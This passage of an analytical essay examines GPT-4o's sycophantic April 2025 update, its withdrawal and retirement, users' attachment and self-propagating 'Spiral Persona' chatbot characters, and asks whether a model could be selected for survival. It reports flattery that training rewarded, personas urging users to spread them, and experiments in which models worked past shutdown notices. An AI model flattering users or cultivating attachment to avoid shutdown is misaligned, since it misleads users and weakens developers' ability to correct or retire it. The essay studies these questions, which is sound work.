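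Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just used as a reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own focus on short-term feedback. Users rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know whether the advice was any good.

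### Removed, restored and retired

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no transition period. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that others announced they had cancelled their subscriptions.

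The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the Plus plan. He said the company "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could choose it again. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

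In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about 190 days after its first removal. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had more of the personality people had missed. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

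The figure of 0.1 per cent probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because the August announcements had restored it only to paying users. If one user in twenty paid and the figure covers everyone, 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o used it on a given day. Wu also reports that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whichever one the user had selected. OpenAI's own decisions had therefore reduced the demand it was measuring.

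The same model could be worth restoring in August and retiring in February, even if its behaviour did not change. For example, a company might have a million subscribers who each pay 20 a month, and an old model that costs 100,000 a month to run. If one subscriber in fifty would cancel without the old model, keeping it saves 400,000 a month in subscriptions. If better replacements reduce this to one in five hundred, keeping it saves only 40,000, which is less than it costs to run, so the company will withdraw it.

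### How attachment can prolong a model's life

GPT-4o's manner could keep it in service longer without anything in the network aiming at survival, just as enthusiasts have saved many steam locomotives that had no goals of their own. Alchian's travellers likewise kept moving without knowing where the petrol was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The warning would be just as serious if the model did not aim to have that effect on users.

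Emotional attachment was only part of the reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of a personal bond in 402 of them (27 per cent). Only 93 posts combined such a bond with practical dependence on the model. Some people had spent a long time learning its quirks and built their work around it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the loss of a friend, and an English-speaking user who complained that the new model contradicted itself. Neither collection shows how common these feelings were among users who posted nothing.

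The protests may have given warmth a function in later models that it did not have in GPT-4o. OpenAI originally rewarded answers for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and being liked. It later made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable in response to users who had refused to give up GPT-4o. These later models are warm partly because warmth had kept people attached to GPT-4o, so keeping people attached is arguably the function for which warmth was selected in them.

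To show that GPT-4o was aiming to survive, we would need evidence that its behaviour changed according to what would help it survive. Researchers could have told it that OpenAI was about to withdraw it for being too warm. If it was warm in order to survive, it should have become less warm, whereas a model that had merely learned a warm style would have stayed warm. They could also have varied what the user wanted. A model that merely flattered users would agree both with those who hoped to save it and with those who were glad to see it go, whereas a model aiming to survive would try to change the second group's minds.

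It might still do so because it was playing a character from science fiction. Researchers would also want to find a representation of the goal of staying in operation and test it by editing it, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in the Sokoban program. The experiments in which other models worked past a shutdown notice cannot provide this evidence. Neither can the eulogy that, as Wu recounts, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write for itself at the launch of GPT-5.

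### Characters that users copy

Some users spread chatbot characters from one conversation to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because they talk constantly about spirals. They typically claim to have awakened, and they encourage users to help similar characters appear. Lopez reports that users post "seeds", prompts meant to produce such a character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", records detailed enough to revive a particular one. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

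A character could spread in this way without wanting to. Suppose 20 people try each posted seed, it works for half of them, and one in ten of those posts their own version. Each post then leads to one more, so the number of posts in each round stays the same. If one version of the character asks to be shared and 12 per cent of the people it works for share it, 100 posts will grow to about 620 after ten rounds. If another version puts people off and only 8 per cent share it, 100 posts will fall to about 11. After a while, most characters people meet will be ones that ask to be shared.

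It is less certain that this happened. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who showed the pattern, so she cannot say how common it is among ChatGPT users. She did not count how many copies each version left, and without those counts we cannot say that some spread because of how they differed. She also wrote that it was still unclear what exactly she was looking at. In most of her cases the character began in GPT-4o, and the cases multiplied suddenly at the start of April 2025. The flattering update came more than three weeks later, so it cannot have started them. Lopez suspects an earlier update, from 27 March.

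Her comparison with parasites depends on harm to the user, not on intention, since parasites such as tapeworms don't intend harm either. She thinks most of the characters are harmful because they reinforce false beliefs, though some cases seemed benign. A reader's comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests instead that users may think they are giving humanitarian aid, because the characters claim to be sentient and to deserve rights. The users would then be acting out of misguided altruism, and the purpose would be theirs rather than the characters'.

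CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a user who joked that "we are being used as copy and paste bots". It reports that in about 30 per cent of cases the characters later organised projects, such as spreading seeds. But a person had to carry out every step, so it is hard to tell whether the characters or the users were adapting. For instance, when moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts, users often set up their own forums. The characters may have suggested this, but committed hobbyists would also do it. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, considers what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction would be that versions which ask to be shared gradually replace versions that people merely enjoy. Researchers could check this by following particular seeds over time.

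### Selfish machines or domestic animals

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers will tend to produce selfish AI systems. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps a system spread at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success), and he thinks AI development will meet all three.

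These conditions make selection possible, but they do not determine which traits it will favour. To predict those traits, Hendrycks argues that companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI systems, with fewer restrictions, will outdo those that hold back, so the cautious will have to follow or lose their influence. He also imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other closely tied to its owner's work or wellbeing. He expects people to switch off the first more readily, so dependence will become more common even if nobody wants it to. The argument holds only if competition stays strong enough, over many generations of models, to keep developers from rejecting such systems. Hendrycks accepts that enough cooperation between developers or countries could prevent this.

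Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions also hold for dog breeding, which has often produced the opposite of selfishness. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they have usually avoided breeding dogs that bite people. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and saying that the dogs' genes use floppy ears to manipulate us into copying them adds nothing to that explanation. They think AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to build and release. Selection would be blind only if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

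They accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and may build AI weapons. They also think technology can become safer under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate them. They answer the worry that engineers don't understand their own models by pointing out that farmers bred crops successfully for thousands of years without understanding genes, though a new potato variety occasionally turned out to be poisonous.

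The flattering update supports Hendrycks more than Boudry and Friederich might like. He had expected training to favour telling users what they want to hear, among other traits. OpenAI controlled every step and still released a model it did not want, because it had rewarded and tested for something slightly different from what it valued. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention a milder form of this, which Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. The comparison with airlines is also weaker here, because users may give a thumbs-up to flattering bad advice without realising it is bad, whereas passengers know when a plane has crashed.

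OpenAI's later decisions fit domestication better. It withdrew the update within days although its test users had liked it, and it retired GPT-4o while some people were still begging it not to. It also removed the warm later model GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Users' attachment helped GPT-4o by keeping it available for about six more months, but OpenAI still made the final decision.

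This record covers one company for less than a year, while Hendrycks's argument is about many companies over a long time. A fairer test would compare developers who discourage attachment with those who encourage it, to see whether the first group loses so many customers that it changes its policy or closes. OpenAI's attempt to make its newer models warmer is consistent with such pressure from customers. But the company also let users adjust the warmth, which it would have had less reason to do if it cared only about attachment.

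The copied characters are closer to being feral, since no company decides which seeds people post. But they still need a company's model to run and a person to copy them. Lopez found that most large models could keep such characters going once they existed, but that GPT-4o was almost the only one to produce them unprompted. OpenAI may have unintentionally cut off their main source when it retired GPT-4o.

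### Whose purpose it was

Many users wanted GPT-4o to last and said so, and when one method failed, some of them tried another. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who responded to the model's coming retirement by trying to recreate it. They could have switched to GPT-5.2 and chosen its friendly tone if they had only wanted a warm chatbot.

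OpenAI, by contrast, kept GPT-4o only as a means of keeping its customers. It restored the model to give them time to move and withdrew it once it thought the replacements were good enough. Some of its staff did not want to keep the model even for that purpose. Wu quotes a member of its technical staff, known online as Roon, who wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was not aligned well enough and that "I hope it dies soon".

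The market put pressure on OpenAI through subscriptions and cancellations, but it had no goal of its own. The pressure came from separate people and weakened as each of them found a substitute or gave up. If we said that the market "wanted" GPT-4o, we might wrongly expect the pressure to continue until the model came back.

This history can be explained without assuming that GPT-4o did more than answer people as it had been trained to. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o would have had the goal of surviving, since OpenAI changed the model several times under the same name. On 17 February 2026, the company stopped offering software developers the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. According to Wu, the newest fixed copy still available to them dated from November 2024, before the updates that had made GPT-4o the model its users were trying to save.
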